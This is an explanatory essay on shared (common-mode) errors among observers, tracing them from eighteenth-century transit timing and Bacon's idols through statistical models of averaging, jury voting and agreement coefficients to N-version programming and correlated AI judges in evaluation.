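# Errors that all human observers share: why replication does not reveal them, and what this means for evaluating AI systems

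## What a shared error is and why disagreement normally exposes mistakes

A shared error, also called a common-mode error, is one that pushes every observer's result in the same direction on the same question. Scientists rely on checking one another's work, often by comparing results. When two people measure the same thing and get different answers, they conclude that at least one of them is wrong. If both are wrong in the same way, they get the same answer, so comparing results does not reveal the error. This can happen wherever people measure or judge things, from timing stars in the eighteenth century to testing AI systems, where people write the questions and mark the answers.

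### The personal equation

Astronomers had to deal with observer error early because much of their work consisted of one person judging when something happened. In January 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for timing star transits too late. A transit is a star's passage across the meridian, the north–south line through the sky overhead. Greenwich set its clock by transits, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock.

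*Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes how the two men worked. The telescope had five vertical wires in its field of view, and the observer listened to a clock that beat once a second while the star drifted across. For each wire, he noted how far away the star was on the last beat before it crossed and on the first beat after, and used the ratio of the two distances to estimate the fraction of a second at which it crossed. He then averaged the times for the five wires to get the time of transit. Maskelyne thought the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. Kinnebrook's times differed from his by eight tenths, and Maskelyne supposed that the younger man had fallen into some confused method of his own.

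He may have been right. The scatter of Kinnebrook's readings from wire to wire was typically 0.35 second in his first autumn and 0.46 second a year later, compared with 0.27 second for Maskelyne. By the end, Kinnebrook was rounding most of his times to the whole second. But Mollon and Perkins point out that there is no independent measure of either man's accuracy, so some of the 0.8-second difference between them could have been Maskelyne's error.

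Friedrich Bessel, an astronomer at Königsberg in Prussia, later took up the case and compared himself with other practised observers. He found himself more than a second ahead of one of them, which made carelessness an unlikely explanation. Astronomers after Bessel called such differences between observers the "personal equation" and began to correct for them (Schaffer 1988, *Astronomers Mark Time*). If one observer habitually recorded transits half a second later than another, they subtracted half a second from the first observer's times. The two sets of times then agreed, but both still contained the error of whichever observer the astronomers had picked as the standard.

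Bessel suspected that observers lost time in switching attention between the clock and the star. Mollon and Perkins estimate that such a switch takes about 0.3 second, and note that two people who switched in opposite directions would disagree. If everyone had instead attended to the clock first and then the star, they would all have seen the star a little too far along and recorded nearly the same wrong time, and Bessel's comparisons would not have revealed the error.

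Detecting such a delay requires a star whose crossing time is known without anyone watching it. William Rogers, director of the observatory at Alfred University in New York State, made such stars out of paper. He attached them to wires on a turning cylinder. As each star passed a fixed wire, the apparatus broke an electric circuit and a pen marked the instant. An observer at a small telescope pressed a key when he judged that the star was crossing a second wire. Rogers knew how long the star took to travel between the two wires, so he could work out from the marks on the paper how early or late the key press was.

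Rogers's *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations* (1869) reported about 8,000 transit observations by Rogers and two colleagues, Tomlinson and Babcock. It distinguished the absolute personal equation, the usual interval between the actual and observed times of a transit, from the relative personal equation, the difference between two observers. On 19 November 1867 Rogers and Tomlinson erred in opposite directions, by 0.118 and 0.096 second, so their times differed by 0.214 second, more than either man's error.

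On the night of 27 April 1868, however, two observers made nearly the same error. One of Rogers's results was off by 0.077 second, and Babcock's was off by 0.071 second in the same direction. If they had compared only these results, they would have found a difference of 0.006 second and thought both were accurate. Tomlinson's result, which was off by 0.047 second in the opposite direction, would have disagreed with theirs, but without the machine nobody could have told whether his time or theirs was better.

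Greenwich had a larger machine by the middle of the 1880s. Christie, then Astronomer Royal, explains in *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich* (1887) that he wanted to measure absolute personal equations under conditions as close as possible to ordinary observing. Clockwork moved a plate past the observatory's working telescope. The plate had four pinholes, lit from behind to look like stars of different brightness, and platinum contacts registered the true times.

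### The four parts of a measurement

What Rogers could see and Bessel could not becomes clearer if one writes any single reading as a sum:

measurement = truth + shared error + individual error + chance

The truth is the value that a perfect measurement would give, here the real moment of transit. The shared error is the average error of the whole group of observers when they use that method on that question. The individual error is how much one observer's readings consistently differ from the rest of the group's. Chance is whatever varies between one person's readings, such as a moment's inattention.

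Call the four parts *T*, *S*, *D* and *E*, and let two observers time the same star. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives

x₁ − x₂ = (D₁ − D₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

*T* and *S* have both dropped out because both readings contain them. A disagreement between observers therefore reflects only their individual errors and chance, not the error they share. Collecting more readings of the same sort does not help, because each one contains the sum of *T* and *S*, and the two cannot be separated using the readings alone. To separate them, an investigator needs to get *T* from another source, as Rogers did with a wire and a pen.

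How much of an error counts as shared depends on the group. On that April night, Rogers and Babcock as a pair had a shared error of 0.074 second and almost no individual error. When Tomlinson is added to the group, the shared error falls to 0.034 second, and most of the error Rogers and Babcock had in common now counts as individual error. Similarly, a visiting astronomer can expose a mistake that everyone at an observatory makes if the visitor doesn't share it, but every human visitor shares the mistakes that all human beings make.

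The parts of an observer's error also change over time. Rogers's personal equation moved from one side of the true time to the other within ten days, although American astronomers measuring longitude had assumed that a man's personal equation stayed the same for weeks. It also shifted by about 0.03 second when he went without food. Rogers noticed that his error shrank once he had learned its size. He suspected that this knowledge was changing how he observed, so he avoided learning his later results until the following July. He admitted that expecting the effect might have helped to produce it.

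### Systematic error, reliability and validity

Textbooks on measurement usually divide error into random error, which varies unpredictably from reading to reading, and systematic error, which pushes readings the same way each time, as a slow clock does. In the four-part sum, chance is random error and the shared error is systematic. Individual error can look like either, depending on how many observers contribute readings. Kinnebrook's lateness was systematic to anyone who had only his readings. But if someone hired a hundred assistants and pooled their times, his lateness and another man's earliness would look like random scatter and largely cancel in the average.

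Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result, whether the same person repeats it or a different person does. Validity is whether it measures what its users say it measures. Kinnebrook's growing scatter was a failure of reliability, which Maskelyne could detect from the Greenwich observing book alone. A failure of validity may leave no trace in the book. Observers with small individual errors, steady habits and a large shared error will be highly reliable, and anyone who saw only how closely their times matched would think them accurate. Poor reliability is still a warning, because readings that vary widely cannot all be close to the truth, but good reliability does not rule out a shared error of any size.

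Sometimes a known fact about the answers can stand in for a second observer. A star is equally likely to transit at any tenth of a second, so the last digits of many recorded transit times should be spread almost evenly from 0 to 9. Mollon and Perkins counted these digits in Maskelyne's and Kinnebrook's records. Maskelyne wrote 0, 2 and 3 too often and avoided the higher digits, while Kinnebrook wrote 0 far too often and almost never wrote 1. Comparing the two men's transit times would not have revealed that both overused 0. The count revealed it because the analysts knew how unbiased digits should be distributed.

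The same distinction separates two kinds of replication. A direct replication repeats a study with the same method to check whether chance produced the result. If a new observer uses the same telescope and clock, the replication also tests for individual error. A replication by a different method tests the same claim with a technique whose likely errors have other causes. If a shared error contributed to the first result, the second technique may avoid that error and give a different answer.

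Photography offered astronomers such a technique. Hedrick (1896), in *On the Variation of the Personal Equation with the Magnitude of the Stars Observed*, compared photographic transits made at Georgetown College Observatory with star catalogues that relied on the eye. He found that observers for the catalogue from Madison, Wisconsin, had timed bright stars too early relative to faint ones, by about 0.015 second for each step of magnitude, the astronomers' scale of brightness. The usual correction for personal equation doesn't remove such an error, because it subtracts one constant from all of a person's times. The evidence is thin, however. One of the three Madison observers made most of the observations, Hedrick set aside the brightest stars, and the corrections to the Greenwich observations for 1889 show no clear trend.

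A second method has its own errors. Rogers estimated that he might have mounted a paper star off centre by the equivalent of 0.02 second, which would have shifted all three observers' times together and cancelled out when he compared them. He also wondered whether people time paper stars as they time real ones, so he and Tomlinson observed real stars. The two men differed by 0.116 second on the sky and 0.093 second on the machine, which is fairly close. But he could check only the difference between two people on the sky, because nobody knew the true time of a real transit. If real stars delay every observer in a way that paper ones do not, his test would have missed it.

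### Where the term "common-mode" comes from

In electronics, a signal often travels along a pair of wires, and engineers split the voltages on the pair into two parts. The differential part is the difference between the wires. The common-mode part appears on both wires with the same sign, and is typically interference that both have picked up from their surroundings. Engineers put the message in the difference, so an amplifier that responds only to the difference suppresses the common part without losing the message. Observers of nature can't remove a shared error this way, because the truth is also common to all their readings, and subtracting one reading from another removes the truth along with the error.

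Safety engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event disables several systems at once. A plant may have two cooling pumps in case one fails, but if both are in the same basement, one flood can stop them both. The second pump protects only against faults that affect one pump and not the other, and a second observer likewise protects only against errors the two observers don't share. Operators soon notice when both pumps stop, but a shared error is harder to detect because the observers appear to confirm each other.

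### How errors come to be shared

Observers can end up with the same error by several routes, and more than one may be at work in the same case.

- They use the same instrument or assume the same constant. If the Greenwich clock was wrong, everyone who timed a star by it recorded the wrong time, however sharp his eyes. A figure that every laboratory takes from the same handbook does the same damage.
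- They have the same senses. People's eyes and ears have limits and delays in common, and a task that runs into one of them will mislead most of the people who try it.
- They have the same concepts. Before observers can count or compare anything they must decide what kind of thing it is, and those who sort the world under the same headings will overlook the same cases.
- They have had the same training. Maskelyne wanted Kinnebrook to return to the method that an earlier Astronomer Royal, James Bradley, had used. Had he drilled his assistant until their times matched, the disagreement would have gone, and any error in Maskelyne's own timing would have become an error of both.
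- They copy one another. The textbook chapter *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* gives the example of a short letter in a medical journal, which stated that addiction was rare in patients treated with narcotics. Later authors cited it in great numbers as support for the safety of opioids. A reader who counted the citations would have seen a large body of opinion, most of it resting on one letter.

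Of the five sources of shared error, only copying stops when investigators keep observers apart, so that nobody sees another's answer before giving their own. Isolation does not correct a faulty clock, a slow eye, a missing category or a lesson that everyone learned at the same school, because these affect each observer even when working alone. "Independent" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that observers did not communicate, which an investigator can arrange, or that their errors are unrelated, which separating the observers does not guarantee.

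### Bacon's idols of the tribe

The idea that a whole species might err together is much older than the personal equation. The English philosopher Francis Bacon set it out in *Novum Organum* (1620), his book on how to study nature. He sorted people's false notions into four groups, which he called idols. The idols of the cave come from an individual's temperament, education and reading, those of the marketplace from the words people use with one another, and those of the theatre from philosophical systems taken on trust. The idols of the tribe come from human nature itself. Bacon denied that the human senses are the measure of things, and compared the understanding to an uneven mirror, which mixes its own shape into whatever it reflects.

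Bacon's idols of the cave are individual errors, and his idols of the tribe are errors shared by everyone. As examples of shared errors, he wrote that people suppose more order in the world than they find, and that once they have adopted an opinion they hold on to it and notice mainly what supports it. He told of a man who was shown a temple hung with tablets from people who had made vows and then escaped shipwreck. The man asked where the portraits were of those who had made vows and drowned. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* reprints the passage in which Bacon calls this preference for confirming cases a "peculiar and perpetual error of the human understanding". More visitors to the temple would not have corrected the error, since they would all have seen the same tablets.

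Bacon also counted the dullness of the senses among the idols of the tribe, and he did not expect much from instruments that merely sharpen them. He trusted well-chosen experiments, in which the senses judge only the outcome, and the outcome decides the question about nature. Rogers's cylinder came close to this, because the observer who had misjudged the star had only to read the distance between two marks on a strip of paper.

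## What happens to a shared error when results are repeated, pooled or compared

Scientists who get different readings usually average them. To see what averaging does to a shared error, suppose that *n* observers each measure the same quantity once, and call the error they share *b*. Each reading then lands somewhere around *T* + *b*, and the standard deviation σ measures how widely the readings scatter around that point. The scatter combines individual error with chance. Provided that one observer's deviation has nothing to do with another's,

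average of the readings = T + b + m

where *m* is the average of the *n* deviations. Positive and negative deviations partly cancel, so *m* tends to shrink as *n* grows, and its average square is σ²/n.

The error of the average is b + m. Its square is b² + 2bm + m², and over many repetitions the middle term averages out to zero, because *m* is too high as much as it is too low. This leaves

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

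Adding observers shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The table gives the results for a shared error of 3 and a scatter of 10. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The 95% interval extends 1.96σ/√n on either side of the average and would contain the truth 95% of the time if *b* were zero.

| Observers | Typical error of the average | Margin of the 95% interval | How often the interval contains the truth |
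|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | ±19.6 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.2 | ±2.0 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | ±0.2 | practically never |

Pooling makes the average more accurate. A hundred observers do much better than one, and ten thousand do slightly better than a hundred. But the confidence interval shrinks much faster than the error, so investigators become more confident than their accuracy justifies. With these figures, the shared error and the individual error left after averaging are equal at about 11 observers, and beyond that most of the remaining error is shared. Ten thousand of these observers are about as accurate as 11 who scatter just as widely but share no error.

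If a second team of 10,000 directly replicates the measurement, its average will probably fall within 0.3 of the first team's, and both will be about 3 too high. Each team will think the other has confirmed its result. If they merge their data, they will get a narrower interval around the same wrong value.

Two American surveys made errors of this kind in 2021. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined estimates of how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week. If the respondents had been a random sample, chance would have moved the weekly figure by only about 0.2 of a percentage point, but they did not represent the population. By the end of May, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data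 paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021), the survey put uptake at 70%, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 53%. The other survey, by the Census Bureau, was 14 points too high, so comparing the two surveys would have shown a difference of only 3 points.

In *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog discussion of the study, the blogger thought it more accurate to say that a small bias persists as the sample grows than that it compounds. Kuriwaki agreed, and explained that the bias becomes a larger part of the total error. He also repeated the study's claim that such surveys can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. The figures for May support this, since a random sample of 10 would typically miss a true value of 53% by about 16 points.

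### How many observers a crowd is worth

Statisticians also describe shared error by how strongly observers' errors correlate over many questions. The correlation ρ is 0 if one observer's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 if their errors rise and fall exactly together. Suppose that each observer's errors average zero over the questions and have variance σ², which now includes whatever part of the error the observers share. Squaring the sum of *n* errors gives *n* squares that average σ² and n(n − 1) cross-products that average ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

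variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As *n* grows, the second part vanishes and the variance levels off at ρσ². A group of fully independent observers would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so setting the two equal gives the effective number of observers, which is how many independent observers would carry as much information as the group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

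The equivalent number of independent observers cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between observers' errors. With a correlation of 0.1, ten observers are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to about 9, and no number of observers is equivalent to more than 10. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such limits for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

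Forecasters show the same levelling off. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that each professional forecaster added to an average improved it by much less than the one before. The paper derives the whole curve from two quantities, the average size of the forecasters' errors and how strongly those errors depend on one another. It also cites Makridakis and Winkler (1983), who averaged the outputs of different forecasting methods and found that the gains diminished just as sharply. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to a panel of nine AI judges and found that they amounted to two effective votes.

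The correlation is unaffected by a shared error that is the same on every question, because it measures only whether errors rise and fall together. Suppose all observers read 3 too high on every question and otherwise scatter independently by 10. Their errors have a correlation of zero, so the formula treats 10,000 observers as 10,000 independent observers, although their average is still 3 too high.

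Now suppose instead that the observers all read 3 too high on half the questions and 3 too low on the other half. The shared part of their error has a variance of 9 and the scatter has a variance of 100, so the correlation is 9/109, or about 0.08. That looks negligible, but it means that no crowd of these observers is worth more than about 12 independent ones, and on any given question a large crowd will again be off by about 3. If *b* is now the average shared error over all the questions, τ² is its variance from question to question, and σ² is again only the scatter, then

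mean squared error = b² + τ² + σ²/n

and the correlation depends on τ² and σ² but not on *b*.

Investigators can measure the constant part of a shared error on a single question with a known answer and subtract it from the answers to other questions. The part that varies from question to question needs a separate correction for each one, but it tends to cancel in a total over many questions, while the constant part adds up. A crowd may therefore get the total about right and many of the individual answers wrong, or get every answer slightly wrong in the same direction.

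### When observers vote

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered what happens when people vote on a question with one right answer. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is greater than one half, and that the votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three voters and about 99% of the time with eleven.

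But jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagined that the wind blew an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror might find the hair convincing, and a larger jury would be just as convinced. They also imagined an outsider who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The outsider will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Condorcet's assumption rules this out, because it implies that once the truth is known, the first ten votes provide no information about the eleventh.

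Dietrich and List therefore assume that the truth affects what evidence turns up, and that the jurors respond only to the evidence. The ideal vote is the one that a perfectly competent observer would cast on that evidence without knowing the truth. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to cast the ideal vote, and that the jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence are independent. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches one. But the ideal vote is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the probability that the majority is right approaches but does not exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

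Suppose the evidence is misleading in 5% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right in 77% of cases, a majority of three in 86%, a majority of eleven in 94%, and a very large jury in 95%.

Other theorists had already allowed jurors to influence one another, for instance by following an opinion leader. Dietrich and List point out that in those models a larger jury still approaches certainty, only more slowly, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. When all the jurors depend on the same evidence, the probability that the jury is right approaches a limit below certainty. Condorcet's result holds again if each new juror brings separate evidence, but courts forbid this, since jurors may use only what they learn in the courtroom. Scientists are free to look for more evidence, but if they only ask more colleagues to read the same data, their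 accuracy is limited in the same way as the jury's.

### What unanimity can prove

The calculations so far assumed the truth was known, but in practice people have only the observers' votes and want to work out the truth. They can do this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, which is simplest to use with odds. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds start at 1 to 1. An observer who is 80% accurate says "yes" four times as often when the claim is true as when it is false, so one "yes" multiplies the odds by 4. If observers are independent, each further "yes" multiplies them by 4 again. Ten in a row bring the odds to about a million to one, a confidence of 99.9999%.

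Now add a 5% chance that something about this question misleads everyone, in which case each observer is 80% likely to give the wrong answer. *n* observers might all say "yes" because the claim is true and the evidence is sound, or because the claim is false and the evidence has misled them. Counting both possibilities, *n* unanimous answers multiply the odds by

(0.95 × 4ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.05 × 4ⁿ + 0.95)

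For large *n* this approaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and never passes it.

| Observers who all say "yes" | Confidence if they are independent | Confidence with a 5% chance that all are misled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 94% | 90% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | just under 95% |

Three observers bring confidence close to its limit, and further observers add almost nothing. Dietrich and List derive the same limit and apply it to reasonable doubt. If a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 95%, then with these figures no jury could convict, even if ten million jurors agreed.

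The ceiling is lower for surprising claims. Because the crowd can multiply the odds by at most 19, a claim that starts with a probability of 10% can reach only 68%, and one that starts at 1% can reach only 16%. A second method can raise the ceiling if it misleads people 5% of the time, independently of the first. When both methods support the claim, they can multiply the odds by up to 19 × 19, or 361, which takes an even chance to 99.7%. Two small groups using different methods can therefore support a claim more strongly than any number of people using one method.

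Further agreement can even reduce confidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups, in which a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a row of people. Witnesses in earlier experiments had identified a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and the analysis assumed that they would pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. The researchers then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased towards the suspect, for instance because nobody else in the row fits the description, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand were biased, the probability of guilt would peak at five unanimous witnesses, and ten would be weaker evidence than three.

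The probability falls because eyewitnesses are poor at this task. Ten of them should almost never agree, even about a guilty suspect, so when they do, a faulty line-up is the more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant they unanimously found guilty. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy, by contrast, confidence never falls as more observers agree, because they are just as likely to agree when the evidence is misleading as when it is sound.

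### Why agreement does not reveal the shared error

The ceiling of 95% comes from the assumed 5% chance that all the observers are misled. In this model, no number of the observers' own answers is enough to estimate that chance.

Suppose ten observers answer thousands of yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to half of them is "yes". On each question the evidence points to one answer, and each observer gives that answer 80% of the time. If the evidence is never misleading, it points to "yes" on half the questions. If it is misleading on 5% of the questions, divided equally between those where the right answer is "yes" and those where it is "no", it still points to "yes" on half. Each split among the observers, such as 10 to 0, 9 to 1 or 8 to 2, is therefore as common in one case as in the other. The same is true if the evidence is misleading on 30% of the questions, so the observers'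 answers cannot show how often it is misleading.

Two kinds of outside knowledge would help to estimate how often the evidence misleads observers. The first is the proportion of right answers that are "yes". If 10% of patients are known to have a disease and a very large panel of doctors diagnoses it in 14%, the evidence must sometimes have misled the panel. If it misleads at the same rate for patients with and without the disease, that rate is 5%, because 10% × 0.95 + 90% × 0.05 = 14%. The second is knowing that observers agree more, or less, when they have been misled, as Gunn and colleagues assumed for faulty line-ups. Neither can come from the votes alone. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a related result for repeated inspections of a single data label.

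Researchers often report an agreement coefficient as evidence that their observers are trustworthy. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two observers agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answering would produce. Two people who both say "no" 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of cases even if neither looks at them, and kappa discounts that agreement.

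Kappa does not discount agreement that comes from a shared error. In the example above, two observers agree when both follow the evidence or both misread it, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of questions. Random answering would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.36. It would be the same whether the evidence was misleading 0%, 5% or 30% of the time. If each observer followed the evidence 98% of the time, kappa would rise to 0.92 but still would not measure how often the evidence was misleading.

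Other coefficients have the same limitation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes coefficients that handle more than two observers, ordered scales or missing answers, and notes that none of them detects a bias that the observers share. A high Cronbach's alpha, which means that the questions in a test rank those who take it consistently, doesn't rule out a shared error either. The chapter points out that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring which AI systems had seen the questions during training.

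Correlations between observers' answers do not reveal shared errors either. Two thermometers in the same garden will give correlated readings because the temperature changes, even if neither affects the other. Calculating the effective number of observers requires the correlation between their errors, which can be worked out only if the right answers are known. Kohli had reference answers, so could record which items each judge got wrong. Kohli then correlated these errors using the phi coefficient, an ordinary correlation for yes-or-no data, because kappa also depends on how common each outcome is.

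Disagreement is more informative, because when two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half their rate of disagreement. The two observers above disagree on 32% of questions, so they must be wrong at least 16% of the time on average. If the evidence is misleading in 5% of cases, they are wrong 23% of the time. Even if two observers agreed on every question, they could both be wrong on any number of them.

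### When a comparison removes the shared error

Many studies need only a difference, such as whether one treatment works better than another. Suppose that the same observers measure two things, A and B, with shared errors *b*(A) and *b*(B). Apart from scatter,

measured difference = true difference + b(A) − b(B)

If a shared error affects the measurements of two objects equally, subtracting one measurement from the other removes the error and leaves the true difference, unlike subtracting two observers' times for one star. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kilograms too high still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about generous judges. A judge who gives 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s may still rank the AI systems in the same order.

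A constant error doesn't change which of two things measures larger, or by how much, however many observers share it. But sometimes the level itself matters. A scale that reads too high will put some people over a medical threshold they haven't reached. A constant error also distorts ratios. Adding 5 to scores of 10 and 5 makes the first look one and a half times the second, when it is really twice as large.

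A shared error does not fully cancel in a comparison of A and B if it depends on something that differs between them. The Madison observers, for example, tended to time bright stars too early. This error cancels when two equally bright stars are compared, but about 0.06 second of it remains when the stars are four magnitudes apart.

Such an error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that everyone who marks essays adds half a point for each hundred words without realising it. Essay A deserves 7 points and has 200 words, and essay B deserves 6 points and has 600 words. On average, A receives 8 and B receives 9. A single marker might still prefer A by chance, but the average of a thousand markers will almost certainly favour B. The order flips only if the shared error favours the worse essay by more than the true difference between the two. If A had deserved 9 points, it would still have won,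 but by 1 point instead of 3. A large measured difference is therefore safer to trust than a small one, provided that investigators have some idea of how strongly the error could depend on length.

The feature may belong to the test itself. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a mathematics benchmark with formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A group of AI systems that has seen more LaTeX in training may score higher than another group that is equally good at mathematics. Every system answers the same questions, but the formatting helps only one group, so subtracting one group's scores from the other's does not remove the advantage.

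Investigators can sometimes arrange for a shared error to cancel. Some judges who compare two answers favour whichever comes first. If each judge sees every pair in both orders, this habit helps each answer once, so its effects cancel. The reversal also exposes the habit, because a judge who prefers the first answer both times has contradicted himself. This works because investigators can change the order without changing the answers. They cannot cancel a preference for longer answers this way, because they cannot swap the lengths of two answers without rewriting them.

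## Why observers who work separately fail on the same cases

Keeping observers apart stops them from copying one another, but it does not guarantee that their errors are unrelated. Checking this requires counting how often they go wrong on the same cases, which takes many observers, many cases and a trustworthy answer to each case. Few fields can supply all three, but software engineers did in the 1980s.

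### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same job, and the computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where a spare part replaces a broken one. The versions are written separately because a copy of a program would contain the same mistakes, while a program by someone else might not share them. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Predictions of how much N-version programming improved reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Under that assumption, if each version failed on one input in a thousand, any two would fail together on one in a million.

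In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They suspected that people who work alone on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program to the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project but could consult any reference books. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

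Knight and Leveson ran the finished programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's. The programs were still very good by this strict standard. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

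If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a particular Irvine program failed on all of them. If those two programs had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

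A majority vote among three of the programs still failed far less often than a single program, on average on about 40 inputs in a million rather than 700. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1 in a million.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding gave the wrong answer. Other students made a mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students checked for only one of the two. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.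 Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The count of 1,255 could be too low. If all 27 students had made a mistake that was also in the reference program, the test would not have recorded a failure. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely, and noted that it would only strengthen their conclusion. Two earlier experiments had no reference program. The experimenters treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not have found a fault that both versions shared.

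### The criticisms and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 acceptance tests served only to screen out programs unfit for the experiment. Their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although Knight and Leveson conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. They also doubted that more testing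 would help. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults behind coincident failures. People who devise tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But a vote compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson had seen this in their own data, where some coincident failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They could find no published count of coincident failures for the UCLA study, so the study had not tested whether the programs failed independently.

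Avizienis thought the problem was too small to give programmers much room to differ, since its specification was 6 pages long and the UCLA one was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. They also defended their use of students, since every university experiment had relied on them. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

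The reply is convincing on whether independence held. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs and also rejected independence. The reply is less conclusive on whether a better process would reduce coincident failures, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the one problem they had studied, and that predictions that assume independence might be too optimistic. The issue is topical again now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

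### Why hard cases produce coincident failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate programmers should be expected to fail together. Their model applies to any group of observers. For each case *x*, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible observers who would get it wrong. Now pick two observers at random and keep them apart. On a given case, one observer's failure has no effect on the other's, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all the cases gives

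P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

Let θ be the probability that an observer fails on a given case. If two observers' failures were independent across cases, the probability that both fail would be (mean θ)². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. When cases differ in difficulty, observers who never communicate will still fail together more often than independence predicts.

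Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. An observer fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%, of cases. Two observers both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, of cases. That is about seven times the rate we would expect if their failures were independent, which is 0.059², or 0.35%. Nearly all of these joint failures are on hard cases.

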